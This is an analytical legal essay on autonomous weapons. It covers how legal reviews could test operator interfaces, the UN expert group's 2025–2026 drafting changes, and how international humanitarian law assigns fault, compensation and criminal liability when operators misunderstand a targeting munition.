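In 2019, Australia described to the UN experts its "system of control", a series of checks that runs from design and legal review through testing and training to the orders for a particular mission. If testers find that soldiers misread a display, the trainers can add a drill or the commander can restrict the weapon's use. The danger is that the people at each stage leave the display for those at the next stage to fix. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of talks in Geneva, records Australia's view that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. Australia also wanted the simulations used in testing to be realistic.

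More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a legally non-binding US initiative from 2023. Under the declaration, personnel should exercise "appropriate care" when they develop, deploy and use military AI. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires appropriate care from anyone who authorises, directs or carries out the use of an autonomous weapon.

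The declaration has no separate measure on interfaces, but it calls for training that lets people who use or approve military AI understand its limits and guard against automation bias. Those people include the platoon's commander. A commander cannot take care over a danger that the launch summary leaves out. The declaration also expects care from developers, which supports the argument that they should have included the warning in the summary.

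### How a legal review could test the interface

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". A review can therefore approve a weapon with conditions. The United States is not a party, but its Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews.

The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews advises lawyers to examine a weapon together with the way soldiers will use it. For the platoon's munition, such a review could begin with the production screen, the printed instructions and the two-day course, rather than a demonstration by the manufacturer. Ordinary soldiers would take the course and then work through recorded attacks, in trials like those described in the previous section. The lawyers would have the trials test whether the operator can recognise a tractor in time to stop the attack, and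 whether the commander knows, when approving the launch, that the software cannot distinguish an armoured ambulance from a troop carrier.

The answers would determine the conditions of use. If operators stop nearly every wrong attack on an open road but miss a third of them when houses and trees clutter the picture, the reviewers could approve the munition for open ground and forbid its use in villages. They could also require a working radio link and a recent drill for operators. The software could enforce some of these conditions as locked limits.

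Software updates raise the question of when to repeat the review. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 recommended reviewing any modification with a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. A narrow reading could exclude changes to the interface. A redesigned screen leaves the targeting software unchanged, but it might double the number of wrong attacks that operators fail to stop. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September 2026, Britain's delegate raised a related problem with a later draft, saying that it addressed whether the modification itself complied with the law rather than how it affected the system's ability to be used lawfully. Brazil recalled an earlier American proposal that referred to substantial changes in the circumstances in which the weapon can be lawfully used. That wording would cover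 a new screen that made the munition unsafe to use in villages.

The case for including the interface in a legal review is strongest when the lawfulness of an attack depends on an operator cancelling it in time if it is wrong. In that case, reviewers who have not watched operators try to cancel attacks have not reviewed the whole weapon. Ukraine argued in Geneva that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain replied, in effect, that simulations are unnecessary if other evidence establishes how a weapon will perform. Other evidence may be enough for a warhead, but it is hard to see what could replace watching people use a display.

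States cannot justify leaving the interface out of an Article 36 review by arguing that the article concerns the weapon, while training and orders are the commander's responsibility. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol accepts that a state need not foresee every possible misuse, but a soldier who follows the instructions and misreads the screen is using the weapon normally.

Practical obstacles to reviewing the interface may matter more. The interface may be a tablet that the army buys separately and uses with several weapons, so no single review covers it. Lawyers may also have no human-factors specialist to advise them. They can't review the final screen if they begin before it exists. If they begin after the state has signed the contract, they can add restrictions, but a redesign will be expensive. Article 36 applies during a weapon's study, development, acquisition and adoption,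 so a state could review an early mock-up and then the finished product.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because states publish little about their reviews. The December draft encouraged states to exchange practices, but only voluntarily and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Britain considered that exchange the most valuable part of the paragraph. Few of the Protocol's more than 170 parties are known to conduct reviews. Ukraine said in Geneva that some parties have no review procedure, while some states outside the Protocol have effective ones.

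### The UN text from December 2025 to September 2026

The UN experts work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so any one state can block a text. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) records that they called for adequate operator training that year. They went further in their December 2025 draft, writing that states "should provide" understandable human-machine interfaces, guidance and instructions, and training on the capabilities and limits of the autonomous functions in the expected conditions. These measures were meant to promote human responsibility and reduce the risk of unintended attacks. The experts also recommended measures against automation bias.

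The draft did not specify who has to understand the interface. An engineer, a trained pilot and a soldier with two hours' instruction could disagree about whether the same interface is understandable. Still, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty on these weapons, welcomed the paragraph that March.

By summer the draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Britain told the group that "traceable" normally means someone can reconstruct the data and logic behind an AI system's output. It wanted the text to refer only to explainability, for the people who decide how to develop and use the weapon. Turkey considered absolute predictability unrealistic for systems that learn. Israel said the standard set by "traceable" was unclear, and joined the United States in asking to delete the subparagraph. Pakistan answered that nobody could ensure accountability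 without traceability. By 3 September, the chair had removed "explainable".

Another small change that week is directly relevant to the interface. The December draft recommended ensuring that the people in command and the operators understood the weapon's capabilities and limits. In September the chair changed this to ensuring that these "can be understood", because he thought actual understanding was difficult to ensure, according to the United Nations transcript. The new wording describes only the weapon, so a state could satisfy it with a 400-page manual that is understandable to someone with time to read it, without checking whether any soldier understood the weapon.

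On the same day, Russia proposed replacing "should" with "are encouraged to" in one paragraph, and India agreed. Switzerland, Ireland and Sweden objected, and the chair left the matter open. The delegates cited the paragraph only by number, but it was almost certainly the one on interfaces, guidance and training. It was in the same place as in the December text, it had a similar list of example documents, and the United Arab Emirates commented on its use of the word "promote".

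The group adopted its report by consensus at a meeting that ran from Friday 4 September into the early hours of Saturday. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported on 6 September that the text was not yet public. During the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to keep the provisions on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. It later reported that the final version no longer contained any of the four, or the references to design and development, ethical considerations and international law beyond IHL. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate also described the deletion of important paragraphs and last-minute changes by a few delegations.

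Human Rights Watch's list of deletions does not include interfaces, guidance or training. The paragraph numbers also suggest that the states kept them. On 3 September, nine numbered paragraphs followed the one on legal reviews. The numbers that Turkey's delegate cited the next evening, in another United Nations transcript, allow for only eight, and the missing one is probably the paragraph on design and development. This evidence does not show whether the states kept the word "should".

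| Subject | December 2025 draft | Draft of 3 September 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfaces, guidance and training | "Should provide" | "Should"; Russia and India wanted "are encouraged to" | Probably kept; verb uncertain |
| Understanding the weapon | Capabilities and limits "are understood" | "Can be understood" | "Can be understood", by the chair's account |
| Legal review of new weapons | "Should" | "Must", in line with each state's obligations | "Must" in the text that Turkey described shortly before adoption |
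| Review of modified weapons | "Should" | Included; the United States said it could not accept this | Uncertain |
| Automation bias | Prevent and mitigate "as much as possible" | "As feasible", which the chair agreed to drop | Not among the reported deletions; wording uncertain |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable | Absent | All except "explainable" | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | Included; Russia wanted the paragraph deleted | References removed |

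The change from "should" to "must" for legal reviews is smaller than it looks. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, put on record that "must" reflects only each state's existing obligations and that it would conduct reviews on that basis. It also stated that nothing in the report requires states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

### The November decision

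The report went to the CCW's Review Conference, which ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026. The parties agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument. According to A News, a group of experts will draft it and recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol. According to the Associated Press report carried by WFTV, the task is to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference did not agree to a proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to start negotiating rules immediately.

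Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that had supported negotiations by September, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Those 70 are a majority of the parties, but a majority was not enough under the consensus rule. Austria argued at a preparatory meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the remaining disagreements, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

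The ICRC also wanted negotiations on a binding treaty and regretted that the conference had not agreed to them. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls realistic testing, predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control, but does not single out interfaces. It proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature. This restriction would spare operators hard cases such as a tractor hauling ammunition.

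Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to choose how, which would leave the interface to national policy. The United States was willing to work with most of the September recommendations on testing, understanding and bias, provided the text tied them more clearly to compliance with IHL. Campaigners accuse both countries of blocking stronger language. Turkey opposes using the experts' work as a basis for a binding instrument. It also said that the text's references to human control do not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Under that reading, a state could field a munition that nobody watches after launch, and the display would matter mainly before launch.

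### Does "should" make training optional?

Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that a few participants in January's consultations wanted legal reviews, testing and training to be obligations, because the draft only recommended them. Some also wanted the text to require new training when an AI system changes. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked the group to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations" from the introduction to those measures, because the measures should themselves become legal requirements. By September the campaign feared that states would treat the measures for human control as an "optional menu".

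The objection is right about the paragraph itself. Norway, which wanted a stronger text, described another "should" paragraph as an encouragement, not an obligation. A state that issued the platoon's munition with a confusing screen and a two-hour course would be ignoring only a recommendation in the report, but its existing duties to take precautions in attack would still apply. Ukraine argued that "should" ought to become "must" for measures against bias because those precautions are compulsory.

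The chair faced the same difficulty with a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons. Some states rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but he thought "should" might weaken existing obligations, so he removed the paragraph. Softer wording on training carries the same risk, because a government could cite it as evidence that its existing duties require little.

Even the wording "must provide understandable human-machine interfaces" would not define "understandable". A manufacturer could test the screen on its own pilots and claim to comply. The experts could fix this during the next two years by requiring trials with ordinary soldiers and commanders, repeated whenever the screen, the software or the training course changes.

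## Is it unlawful to use a weapon that its operators do not understand?

No rule of IHL expressly forbids an army from issuing a weapon that its soldiers do not understand, or a soldier from firing one. But an attack can be unlawful if its planners cannot tell what the weapon is likely to hit, because they then cannot verify targets or weigh civilian harm as Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I require. Lawyers disagree about how much users must know, and about whether the fault lies with the users or with the state that gave them the weapon. Depending on how these questions are answered, a state may have broken its obligations and owe compensation even if nobody has committed a crime.

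### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. This standard is often traced to the 1948 trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops destroyed houses across Finnmark and Troms and forced out the inhabitants as they retreated through northern Norway in late 1944. He argued that this was needed to slow a Soviet advance, which never came. The American judges at Nuremberg considered the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" and acquitted him on this charge.

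Rendulic's case was a weak basis for a rule. Nobuo Hayashi, who co-edited a book about it, summarises the problems in the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023). Historians found that Rendulic thought some demolition necessary, but that the plan to devastate the whole region probably came from the Nazi governor of Norway, with Hitler's approval. The prosecutors never asked why Rendulic had not varied the destruction according to the threat in each area. The judges accepted his account and left the legal source of their rule unclear.

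States adopted the rule anyway, and it has since become stricter. According to Hayashi, a mistake must now be reasonable as well as honest, and it is unreasonable if the attacker made it because they failed to check the available information. An officer who sincerely believed the label on the screen has therefore met only the honesty requirement.

The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal (ICTY) gave the standard its usual modern wording in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked what a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected from reasonable use of the information available. Although the test comes from a criminal trial, lawyers also use it where nobody is accused of a crime, because it is an interpretation of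 the ordinary proportionality rule.

Because the standard assumes a "well-informed" person, an officer cannot use careless ignorance as an excuse. An artillery officer, for example, could hardly claim not to have known that shells scatter. The standard also takes account of the actual circumstances, which protects an officer who had two minutes to decide and a broken radio. It is less clear what a well-informed company commander would know about recognition software. Most commanders would probably now accept that such software makes mistakes, but few could say that snow or tractors make this particular munition unreliable.

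### Does "available" include what a better display would have shown?

A better display would have warned the platoon that nobody had tested its munition in snow, and a longer course might have taught the soldiers this. Whether that information was available depends on where it was held before the attack.

If the warning was in a menu on the operator's tablet, the operator had it, although a court might excuse someone who had no time to look. If it was in a report at the manufacturer, the platoon did not have it, but under the Belgian declaration described earlier, a brigade commander who had time to ask for it might still be at fault. If nobody had ever tested the munition in snow, nobody could have obtained an error rate, but the army could still have known that the test was missing.

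A commander in battle is therefore not at fault for missing a warning that the designers did not put on the screen. But the platoon's commander knows that the course and the instructions did not cover snow. A reasonable commander can notice this gap and ask about it, move the search box or choose another weapon. Soldiers who have never been told that the conditions a weapon was tested in matter will probably not notice the gap, which is a reason to look at the people who planned their course.

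In 2000, a committee advising the ICTY's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 air campaign wrote that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on targets and direct their forces to use available technical means to identify them. On that view, the information available in an attack depends partly on what commanders arranged beforehand.

The same committee was lenient towards people who acted on wrong information from others. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners thought the building was a Yugoslav arms agency. The committee thought the aircrew was not responsible for having the wrong target, and it advised against prosecuting senior leaders whom another agency had misinformed. An operator who relies on the army's instructions for a munition is in much the same position as that aircrew.

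Hayashi's article extends this reasoning to superiors in the chain of command. Armies distribute knowledge among their personnel and sometimes withhold it. A drone operator can hardly check every piece of target data, so whether the operator's belief was reasonable may depend on how superiors reached their judgements. If a ministry knew that a munition failed in snow and didn't tell the troops, the platoon's mistake might be reasonable even though the ministry's conduct was not.

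A standard based on what a reasonable commander would do could also fall as armies change. If no army tells its officers how often recognition software is wrong, the ordinary officer will not know, and that ignorance will begin to look normal. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection may gradually weaken as armed forces accept limited human judgement and rely on probabilities instead. It calls on each state to set out in its doctrine how it will maintain the standard.

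### What is feasible for a platoon in combat?

If "feasible" means practicable, as in the British declaration, the law cannot require a platoon under fire to test a neural network. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, argue that it is unrealistic to expect a commander to fully analyse a weapon when lives are at stake, or to follow how its algorithm works. At that point the commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will perform in that situation. They want designers and reviewers to do the more difficult analysis earlier and pass on simple restrictions, such as a list of conditions in which nobody may use the weapon.

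Even with only a few minutes, the platoon can tighten the munition's search limits or instead fire a weapon that a soldier aims at a vehicle in plain view. Which of these is practicable depends partly on the danger to the platoon's own soldiers. If the platoon can see three tanks approaching along an empty road, launching the munition may be reasonable even though nobody knows how it performs in snow, because there is little else for it to hit. Not knowing how it performs matters far more over an inhabited village.

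Urgency reduces the amount of checking that the law requires, but it does not make an unidentified vehicle a lawful target. Under Article 52(3) of the Protocol, when there is doubt about whether an object normally used by civilians, such as a tractor, is serving a military purpose, attackers must presume that it is not. However, this presumption deals with doubt about how someone is using a tractor, while the platoon's software may not recognise a tractor at all.

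In 2004, a claims commission for the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia decided a somewhat similar case. Eritrean aircraft sent to bomb the airport at Mekele had dropped cluster bombs near a school. Eritrea said that it had very few experienced pilots and ground crews and had to use beginners. The commission accepted this, because the law requires only feasible precautions. It still held Eritrea liable, because two of the bombing runs had missed so badly that they showed a lack of essential care, and because Eritrea had not taken appropriate steps afterwards to prevent a repetition.

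The case did not involve an autonomous weapon, and the commission did not specify how much training the pilots should have had. But its decision suggests that a state short of skilled people may send beginners into combat, though it is still responsible for how carefully it uses them. An army could apply this at platoon level by giving its least trained operators the tightest limits on area, time and target type.

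### Is it enough to know how the weapon behaves?

One view is that users need to know what a weapon does but not why it does it. Few soldiers who fire a guided missile could explain how its seeker processes an image, and nobody considers the launch unlawful for that reason.

The Australian legal scholar Tim McFarland gives the legal basis for this reading in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*. No IHL treaty or customary rule refers to autonomous weapons, and IHL has very few rules on how people should control any weapon. States already tolerate missiles that nobody can guide in flight and mines that lie unsupervised for long periods. McFarland's 2020 book, as quoted in Westphal's review *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, concludes that IHL "presents no impenetrable barriers" to developing and using autonomous weapons. Dunlap also holds, in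 *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*, that the law for other weapons covers autonomous ones.

McFarland's best argument, in *Autonomous control is human control*, is that people write the software, so running it carries out a decision process that people chose earlier. The post appears on an ICRC blog but does not give the ICRC's position. A commander who activates the weapon still decides to attack, though perhaps in broader terms than someone who picks a single vehicle. In some circumstances, commanders can therefore meet their duties by relying on the weapon, just as they rely on a fuse.

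The comparison with a missile has limits. Someone usually chooses the missile's target, and testers can describe much of its error as a distance from the aim point, which changes little from one village to the next. Recognition software makes errors that depend on what else is in the area, so a soldier who has watched a munition that uses it hit ten tanks in a field may have learned very little about how it behaves among tractors.

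McFarland lists the tendency of automated systems to fail when they meet challenges their developers did not plan for among the risks that users have to manage. He also requires the responsible people to have sufficient information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its interaction with targets and surroundings, and sufficient ability to change that behaviour as circumstances require. *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, a July 2026 JURIST commentary, presents his views as more permissive than those of most scholars and states. They are more permissive on whether a person has to supervise the weapon, but even his reading of the law would require more information than a platoon has if it cannot say what its munition might attack.

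### Do users have to foresee every possible strike?

According to the ICRC (2026), commanders must assess in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must allow for any relevant change that is reasonably foreseeable between activation and strike. The ICRC thinks this is possible only with strict limits on the weapon and where people use it. On this view, a commander who does not understand the weapon well enough to make this assessment may not use it.

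The text of the Protocol supports the ICRC's position. Attackers have to weigh the harm that "may be expected" against the advantage "anticipated", which they cannot do without some forecast of what the weapon will hit. Kwik and Van Engers conclude that a state that uses fully opaque AI in a weapon arguably could not comply with IHL. They would also treat a weapon as unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility of it behaving unforeseeably. Boulanin and colleagues find that using a weapon whose effects people cannot sufficiently foresee would most likely be unlawful.

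The law also limits some weapons regardless of what their users know. Kwik and Van Engers give the example of the Orkan, an unguided rocket that Croatian Serb forces fired at Zagreb. In 2007 the ICTY found that the Orkan was an indiscriminate weapon in that attack because it could not hit specific targets there. It would have been just as indiscriminate if the crew had not known how widely the rockets scattered.

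One objection is that the standard is too high for officers to meet in practice. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* calls it unrealistic to expect all commanders to understand how AI systems work, and adds that some unpredictability may be useful in battle. But the ICRC's test concerns effects, so a commander could meet it without knowing how a neural network learns. A munition can also surprise the enemy while the commander can still foresee what it might hit. For example, it might vary its route at random but stay inside a fixed area and attack only tanks.

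A harder objection is that nobody has said how certain the forecast must be. IHL does not demand a perfect weapon, and an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. "Reasonably foreseeable" leaves room for judgement but does not specify an error rate. The ICRC (2026) has also asked states for a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons. The ICRC's opponents can argue that if such a treaty is needed, existing law must be less clear than the ICRC maintains, although states often write treaties to spell out what they already consider unlawful.

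Understanding a weapon is also not enough to make its use lawful. A commander who understands a munition well enough to know that half of the vehicles it flags in a village will be civilian has a strong reason not to use it there.

The platoon might instead launch without any idea of the error rate and, by luck, destroy a tank. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish two readings of IHL. Under the first, IHL regulates only effects, so any mix of people and machines is acceptable if the expected or actual effects are lawful. Under the second, IHL also requires people to make certain judgements themselves. A lawyer who takes the second reading would more readily call the lucky launch unlawful, because nobody knew enough to make those judgements. Nobody is likely to bring a claim, though, because there is no civilian damage to compensate.

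### Is the state that issued the weapon mainly at fault?

Officials in the defence ministry designed the display, set the length of the course and decided what to test, and they had more time and information than the platoon. This is the best argument for placing the main fault on the state. The Patriot shootdowns support it, since those crews largely did what the army had taught them.

Additional Protocol I places several duties on states before and during a war:

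- **Article 80** requires them to give orders and instructions that ensure compliance with the Protocol, and to supervise how their forces carry these out.
- **Article 82** requires them to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to commanders at the appropriate level. The advisers also help to decide what instruction the troops should receive.
- **Article 83** requires them to include IHL in military training, in peacetime as well as in war.
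- **Article 87** requires them to make commanders responsible for preventing breaches and for ensuring that their subordinates know their obligations, in proportion to each commander's level of responsibility.

These articles are mainly about teaching law, so a ministry could claim that a lecture on distinction and proportionality satisfies them, even if its soldiers know almost nothing about the munition. The best answer to that claim is Article 80, which requires instructions that ensure compliance. An order to attack only military vehicles cannot ensure compliance if neither the operator nor the commander knows that the software may mistake a tractor for a troop carrier. This is an inference, since the Protocol does not expressly require states to teach soldiers a weapon's error rates.

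A legal adviser at brigade headquarters would usually be enough to satisfy Article 82, provided that the adviser has seen the conditions attached to the weapon's legal review and explained them to the company commanders. The article does not require a lawyer in every platoon.

The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it is a party to the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which requires states to issue their land forces instructions that conform to its rules.

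Blaming the state for poor training can mislead commanders into thinking that the decision to use the weapon is no longer theirs. Poor training does not release them from their duties under Article 57, and both they and the state can be at fault. A commander may normally rely on the army's instructions, since nobody could fight otherwise, but that reliance stops being reasonable once there is an obvious reason to doubt them.

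For the platoon, the strongest reading combines parts of all three views. The company commander needs a reasonable basis for predicting what the munition will attack in that village, but does not need to understand the neural network. The two-day course did not provide that basis. If there was time to ask, or to move the box to an empty stretch of road, launching over the houses would probably breach the duty to take precautions. If there was no time and no alternative, the commander's conduct is easier to defend, and the main complaint becomes the failure to instruct the platoon.

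### Honest mistakes and compensation

Under Article 91, a party to a conflict that violates the Geneva Conventions or the Protocol must pay compensation "if the case demands". It is also responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. The 1907 Hague Convention, which binds the United States, contains nearly the same rule. A state therefore remains responsible for the acts of an operator who ignored a warning or disobeyed an order.

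A claimant still has to show that there was a violation. International law has no general excuse for states that make honest mistakes, but many IHL duties depend on what the attacker could reasonably have known. Hayashi's Lieber Institute article summarises the lawyer Yasmin Naqvi's view that a commander who acts reasonably on the available information does not violate IHL, even if the assessment turns out to be wrong. If the platoon's commander made a reasonable mistake about the tractor, the attack itself may not entitle the farmer's family to anything under Article 91.

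The family's country could then point to an earlier failure, arguing that the ministry had a report on poor results in snow and that, because the ministry and the platoon are parts of one state, the state had the information. This argument is sensible, because otherwise a ministry could protect itself by telling its soldiers nothing. But it is uncertain whether a tribunal would combine the knowledge of different offices to find a breach of Article 57. The claimant would also need records of the tests, the course and the screen, which the other state holds. According to Boulanin and colleagues, a weapon can be used lawfully only if its effects can be traced back to the people responsible, partly because nobody can assess state responsibility otherwise.

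A mistake is harder to excuse the second time, because after the first destroyed tractor the army knows about the danger, even if the next platoon does not. Kwik and Van Engers explain that a state's duty to suppress violations includes investigating them and changing its instructions to keep them from happening again. If other munitions carry the same software, the correction has to cover them too.

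States often pay for such mistakes without conceding that they broke the law. In 1989 Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Iran Air Flight 655, under civil aviation treaties. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled on the merits. The United States agreed to pay the families of 248 Iranian victims $61.8 million, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the other victims. The payment was part of a $131.8 million package that also covered unrelated claims. The United States expressed deep regret but did not admit liability, and it had announced in 1988 that any compensation would be voluntary.

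The United States dealt with the Belgrade embassy bombing similarly, paying $4.5 million for the dead and injured and later $28 million for the damage to the building. Such payments help families who might otherwise wait years for a judgment or never get one. But the 1996 settlement left open whether the crew of the Vincennes had taken all feasible precautions, and whether the Navy should have given them a screen that showed altitude. A government seeking compensation for a badly designed display cannot cite the settlement as a precedent on either point.

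## Who can be prosecuted or sued after an unlawful strike?

The payments for Iran Air Flight 655 came from a government and did not depend on any sailor having committed a crime. Criminal courts try individuals, and to convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors must prove that the person carried out a prohibited attack with a guilty state of mind. Someone who made an honest mistake usually lacked that state of mind, so an attack can violate IHL without anyone being guilty of a war crime.

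An American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 people. The US military's investigation found that its personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It did not call the attack a war crime, because it concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, but none faced criminal charges.

In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), the lawyer Marta Bo wrote that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. Lawyers can therefore only predict how courts would apply older rules to such cases.

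### What counts as a guilty state of mind?

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains two relevant war crimes. One is intentionally directing attacks against civilians (Article 8(2)(b)(i)). The other is intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage (Article 8(2)(b)(iv)).

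Article 30 sets the general standard of intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it, or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if the accused therefore lacked the required intent or knowledge. Unlike the reasonable commander standard, Article 32 does not require the mistake to be reasonable, although judges are less likely to believe that the accused made an unreasonable one.

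Anyone who deliberately sets a munition to attack buses is guilty on every reading of the law. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) extends this to a user who is practically certain that the attack will hit civilians. That certainty can depend on how many weapons a person launches. If half of the vehicles a munition flags are civilian, as on the road described earlier, a commander who launches one munition has an even chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, which is far from certain. With seven munitions, each with the same independent chance, the probability of hitting at least one is 1 − 0.5^7, or about 99 percent. A brigade commander who knows the error rate and approves all seven may therefore have the knowledge that Article 30 requires, while seven platoon commanders who approve one each do not. It is unclear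 whether a court would add the launches together.

Additional Protocol I has a wider standard than the Rome Statute. Article 85 covers unlawful attacks committed "wilfully" that cause death or serious injury. Under the Red Cross commentary, "wilfully" includes recklessness, meaning that a person is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. The ICTY agreed, and both excluded ordinary negligence. So a commander who foresaw that the munition might well hit civilians, and launched it anyway without good reason, could be guilty under the Protocol but not under the Rome Statute. Many countries have their own definitions, and some accept a lower standard than the ICC.

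Some lawyers argue that the Rome Statute also covers accepted risks. They rely on *dolus eventualis*, a concept from continental European law that applies when someone foresees a likely harm and accepts it. The text of Article 30 weighs against this argument, since a risk is not something that "will occur". Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads the ICC's decisions on Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as rejecting liability for accepted risks. But "intentionally" in Article 8 might have its own meaning, and Bo and colleagues treat the question as open.

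In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo found that a wider reading of the required mental state would better cover someone who launches an AI-enabled attack knowing it might hit civilians. But she found that even this lower standard would not be met in most cases where people and machines work together, because working with the machine changes what people notice and believe. An operator who trusts the label "armoured vehicle" has not accepted the risk of killing bus passengers, because that risk never came to mind. Automation bias can therefore make an operator both more dangerous and harder to convict.

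The law professor Kevin Jon Heller doubts that this is a special problem. A soldier who sincerely mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank is not a war criminal today, and neither is one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. He argues that autonomous weapons create a gap in accountability only if they cause more such blameless mistakes than soldiers do, and he expects them to cause fewer. Bo replies that nobody has good statistics on human targeting errors to compare with the machine's. She also thinks that armies use the word "mistake" too readily. The analyst can feel innocent by blaming the commander for demanding a low casualty estimate, the commander can feel innocent by blaming the analyst's file, and both can also blame the software.

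Heller is right about the individual soldier, because the law should not punish the same honest belief more severely when it was based on information from a screen. But he counts only mistakes in his comparison, and does not consider whether someone could have prevented them at an earlier stage.

Bo and colleagues point out that neither treaty makes it a war crime merely to neglect the precautions that Article 57 requires before an attack. A prosecutor can use the neglect only as evidence of something worse, such as an intention to hit civilians. Using a weapon outside the conditions that its legal review allowed can also be evidence of what the user knew. A commander who has read a manual that forbids launches over villages will find it hard to claim ignorance of the danger.

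### Is it a crime not to press stop?

People who supervise autonomous weapons may do harm mainly by failing to intervene. In an example on the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* page, a weapon programmed to attack tanks instead targets a bus full of civilians. Suppose the platoon's operator clearly sees the bus, has 19 seconds left, and deliberately lets the attack continue. This is no longer an honest mistake, but the operator launched the munition lawfully and then failed to stop it.

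The Protocol is clearer than the Rome Statute on liability for failing to act. Its Article 86 requires states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act by someone who had a duty to act, and Article 57 gives the attackers a duty to cancel. The Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions because the delegates negotiating it could not agree on one. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) identifies a further difficulty. Liability for failing to act usually requires a crime defined by its result, such as a death. The Protocol's version of the crime meets that condition because it requires death or serious injury. The Rome Statute instead punishes the conduct of directing an attack, whatever the result, and it is not obvious that someone who fails to cancel an attack has directed it.

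A national court could convict the operator if its law treats such a failure as equivalent to an act. The prosecution would still have to prove that the operator recognised the bus, knew the stop control would work, and had time to use it.

### When is a commander guilty of someone else's crime?

A commander who orders an unlawful attack is directly liable for it. Command responsibility is for commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets several conditions for military commanders:

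- **Effective control.** The commander must have a real ability to influence what the subordinates do. Formal rank is not enough.
- **Knowledge.** The commander knew, or "should have known" in the circumstances, that they were committing or about to commit crimes.
- **Failure to act.** The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, stop them or report them to the authorities.

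The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) standard, "should have known", covers negligence, so the prosecution does not have to prove intent. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) used a narrower standard, "had reason to know", which requires that the commander had some information that put them on notice. A colonel who never asked for reports might escape liability under the ICTY's wording but not under the ICC's.

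The ICC's most important decision on these conditions concerns Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. Trial judges convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In June 2018, the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had wrongly assessed the measures he took, partly because they paid too little attention to how hard it is to control troops in a foreign country from a distance. It also held that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, and that judges should not list afterwards everything that might have helped.

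After Bemba, a prosecutor would have to say what a commander could realistically have done. A brigade commander 50 km from the platoon can do almost nothing in the 25 seconds before impact. But the commander could have taken a dangerous operator off the weapon a week earlier, and failing to do that is easier to prove and harder to excuse.

### Why the munition is not a subordinate

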